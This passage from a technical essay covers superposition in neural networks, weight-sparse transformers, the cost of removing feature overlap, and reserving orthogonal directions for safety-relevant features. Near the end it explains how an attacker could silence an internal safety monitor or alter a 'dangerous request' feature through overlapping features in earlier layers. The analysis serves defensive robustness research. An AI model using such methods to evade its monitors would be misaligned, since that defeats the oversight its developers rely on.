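which is 128 when each neuron splits in two and each clause has four inputs. But a sub-neuron also needs all four inputs to compute one clause by itself. With eight neurons split in two, the same approximation gives a 37 percent chance that no sub-neuron receives all the inputs of a given clause. This probably accounts for much of the difference between random splits and splits that respect the clauses.

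Kong and colleagues also measured overlap. One measure, the similarity between neurons' weight vectors, is not very informative, for the reason the pentagon illustrates. A better one is *feature capacity*, the fraction of a dimension that each clause has to itself. In networks that began with eight neurons, the total capacity for eight clauses rose from 3.9 to 7.0 out of a possible 8.

The original network had one neuron for every clause, enough to keep them separate, but training didn't produce that arrangement. *Spectral Superposition* describes a similar theoretical result from Lecomte and colleagues, that neurons can become polysemantic by accident even when a network has enough capacity. It may therefore be possible to avoid some overlap without losing accuracy.

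These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the effect on adversarial attacks is unknown. Kong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept in small networks. An equal number of nonzero weights doesn't guarantee equal speed, because the hardware has to handle irregular patterns of zeros and a longer list of activations.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a more extreme form of sparsity to language models. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which discouraged spreading a feature over many neurons.

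The researchers looked for the smallest part of each network that could perform a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the equivalent parts of dense models with the same overall performance. The part that closed strings had nine connections. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports understandable descriptions for up to 20 to 30 percent of the nonzero weights that most affected performance, compared with 0 to 3 percent in dense models.

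Sparse directions can overlap as much in total as dense ones, so small circuits are not a direct measure of overlap. Suppose 128,000 features share 4,096 dimensions, and each feature's direction has only four nonzero entries, randomly placed and equal to 0.5 or −0.5. Each feature then overlaps with only about 500 others, usually by 0.25 or −0.25. With random dense directions, it would overlap very slightly with nearly all of them. The sum of the squared overlaps is about the same in both cases, so an attacker with a limit on the total length of the perturbation gains a factor of about 5.7 either way. If the limit applies to each feature separately, sparse directions are much better for the defender, because the sum of the absolute overlaps is about 13 times smaller.

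Gao and colleagues also widened their sparse networks without adding nonzero weights, which could reduce total overlap if the number of features stayed the same. But they describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, sparser networks were worse at predicting code. Larger networks compensated for this, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

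The researchers found one adversarial input by reading a circuit. The network chose whether to end a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list dilutes this average, so the researchers expected the network to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. The same attack worked on dense models of similar ability.

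This failure comes from a poor method of counting, and it would occur even if no two features overlapped. Sparsity didn't prevent the error, but it let the researchers trace it to a particular step, which is very hard in a dense model. Being able to trace errors may be the more useful benefit for security.

### How much superposition saves

A network that kept its features from overlapping without becoming wider would have to drop some of them. At its current width, Llama could keep orthogonal directions for only about 3 percent of the tokens in its vocabulary. Two theoretical results help show what a network gains by accepting some interference instead.

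The first result, on accuracy, comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review. They predict that under strong superposition a network's loss falls in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width. They assume that the feature directions are spread evenly through the space. The average squared overlap between two such directions is about $1/m$, so the squared error from interference shrinks at the same rate. The prediction holds numerically in their toy model. It also fits measurements from open language models, although there they treat each token as one feature and examine only the output layer.

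If the law holds, doubling the width halves this part of the loss. The attacker's gain, $\sqrt{d/m}$, falls by only 29 percent, or less if the wider network represents more features. Ordinary performance can therefore improve faster than resistance to interference attacks.

Adler and Shavit studied the cost of computing with overlapping features, which is higher than the cost of just storing them. As *Spectral Superposition* states their result, a network that computes $d'$ outputs in superposition needs at least on the order of

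$$\sqrt{d'\log d'}\ \text{neurons} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d'\log d'\ \text{parameters}$$

for a broad class of tasks, such as rearranging a list. The reason is that there are $d'!$ ways to rearrange $d'$ items, and the weights have to specify which one the network should perform. For 128,000 items this takes about 2 million bits. With one square layer and one bit per weight, the layer must be at least 1,410 neurons wide.

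The bound assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers, that each weight stores a limited number of bits, and that the same architecture must be able to perform every task in the family, given suitable weights. A particular task may need a narrower network. The bound is only a lower bound, so a network of that width may still be too narrow.

Without superposition, the network would need 128,000 neurons for the same task, about 90 times the minimum number. But each neuron would need only one nonzero incoming weight, whose position can be recorded in 17 bits. The total is 2.2 million bits, barely more than the minimum number of bits. Most of the extra memory and computation in a wide network therefore goes to storing and multiplying zeros. Sparse designs are appealing because they avoid this, but current hardware and training methods are much better suited to dense ones.

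### The cost compared with a bounds check

If bounds checks made each memory access take three times as long, a program that did nothing but access memory would take three times as long to run. Real programs would slow down less because they also do other work, and compilers can remove some checks when they can prove that an index is valid. The largest burden of memory safety is usually rewriting old code, which developers do once.

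In the Llama example, each square matrix would require nearly 1,000 times as much computation per token. Removing overlap from a dense network also takes more computation with every feature the network has to represent, whereas a bounds check takes about the same amount for a buffer of ten bytes as for one of a million.

### Protecting only a few features

Reserving orthogonal directions for only a few safety-relevant features would take much less capacity. The table shows how much the other features would lose if Llama's output layer reserved a dimension for each of several tokens, assuming 128,000 tokens and evenly spread directions.

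| Protected tokens | Other tokens per remaining dimension | Attacker's gain on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 32.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 41.0 | 6.4 |
| 2,000 | 60.1 | 7.8 |

Protecting 100 tokens would hardly affect the others. Whether it would protect those 100 from attack depends on how the network uses them.

When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class orthogonal in their toy classifier, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs, but this doesn't show that the orthogonal class is itself safe.

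Adding a sixth, protected class to the pentagon shows why. Its direction is at right angles to the plane of the other five. Suppose an input contains evidence of 1 for the protected class and none for the rest, and an attacker wants the network to answer class 1. The attacker can raise class 1's score by changing the evidence for the four classes that overlap with it. A perturbation of length 0.53 makes the two scores equal, even though the input then contains evidence of 0.71 for the protected class and 0.29 for class 1. If all six classes were orthogonal, the attacker would need a length of 0.71. The protected class's score stays accurate, but the network compares it with class 1's score, which the overlap has inflated.

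Orthogonality works better when a decision depends on the protected feature alone. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a feature's readout exceeds 0.5, and the feature is present at strength 1. If its direction is orthogonal to the rest, an attacker can silence the alarm only by halving the feature. In the pentagon, a perturbation of length 0.41 could silence it without changing the feature.

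Even a reserved dimension protects only one step of the computation. A network calculates a feature such as "this request is dangerous" from many simpler features in earlier layers, which may overlap. An attacker who creates false readings there can change the protected feature before it reaches its reserved dimension. The toy classifier didn't have this problem because the evidence for each class came straight from the input. In a deep network, developers would have to protect everything the feature depends on, and the number of reserved dimensions could grow quickly.

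They would also need a way to ensure that training preserves the choice. In some of their toy models, Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's initial weights so that each expert began with particular features. An expert often represented the most important of these features in a direction of its own. But in a larger experiment with this method, about a third of the 1,000 experts represented no feature without overlap, so it does not guarantee protection.

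The output layer of a language model is the most practical place to start removing overlap, because the tokens' directions are available there and removing overlap need not harm ordinary performance, as with Madl's edit to "seven". For a feature in a middle layer, developers would have to find its direction and then show that the rest of the network had no other way to represent the same thing.
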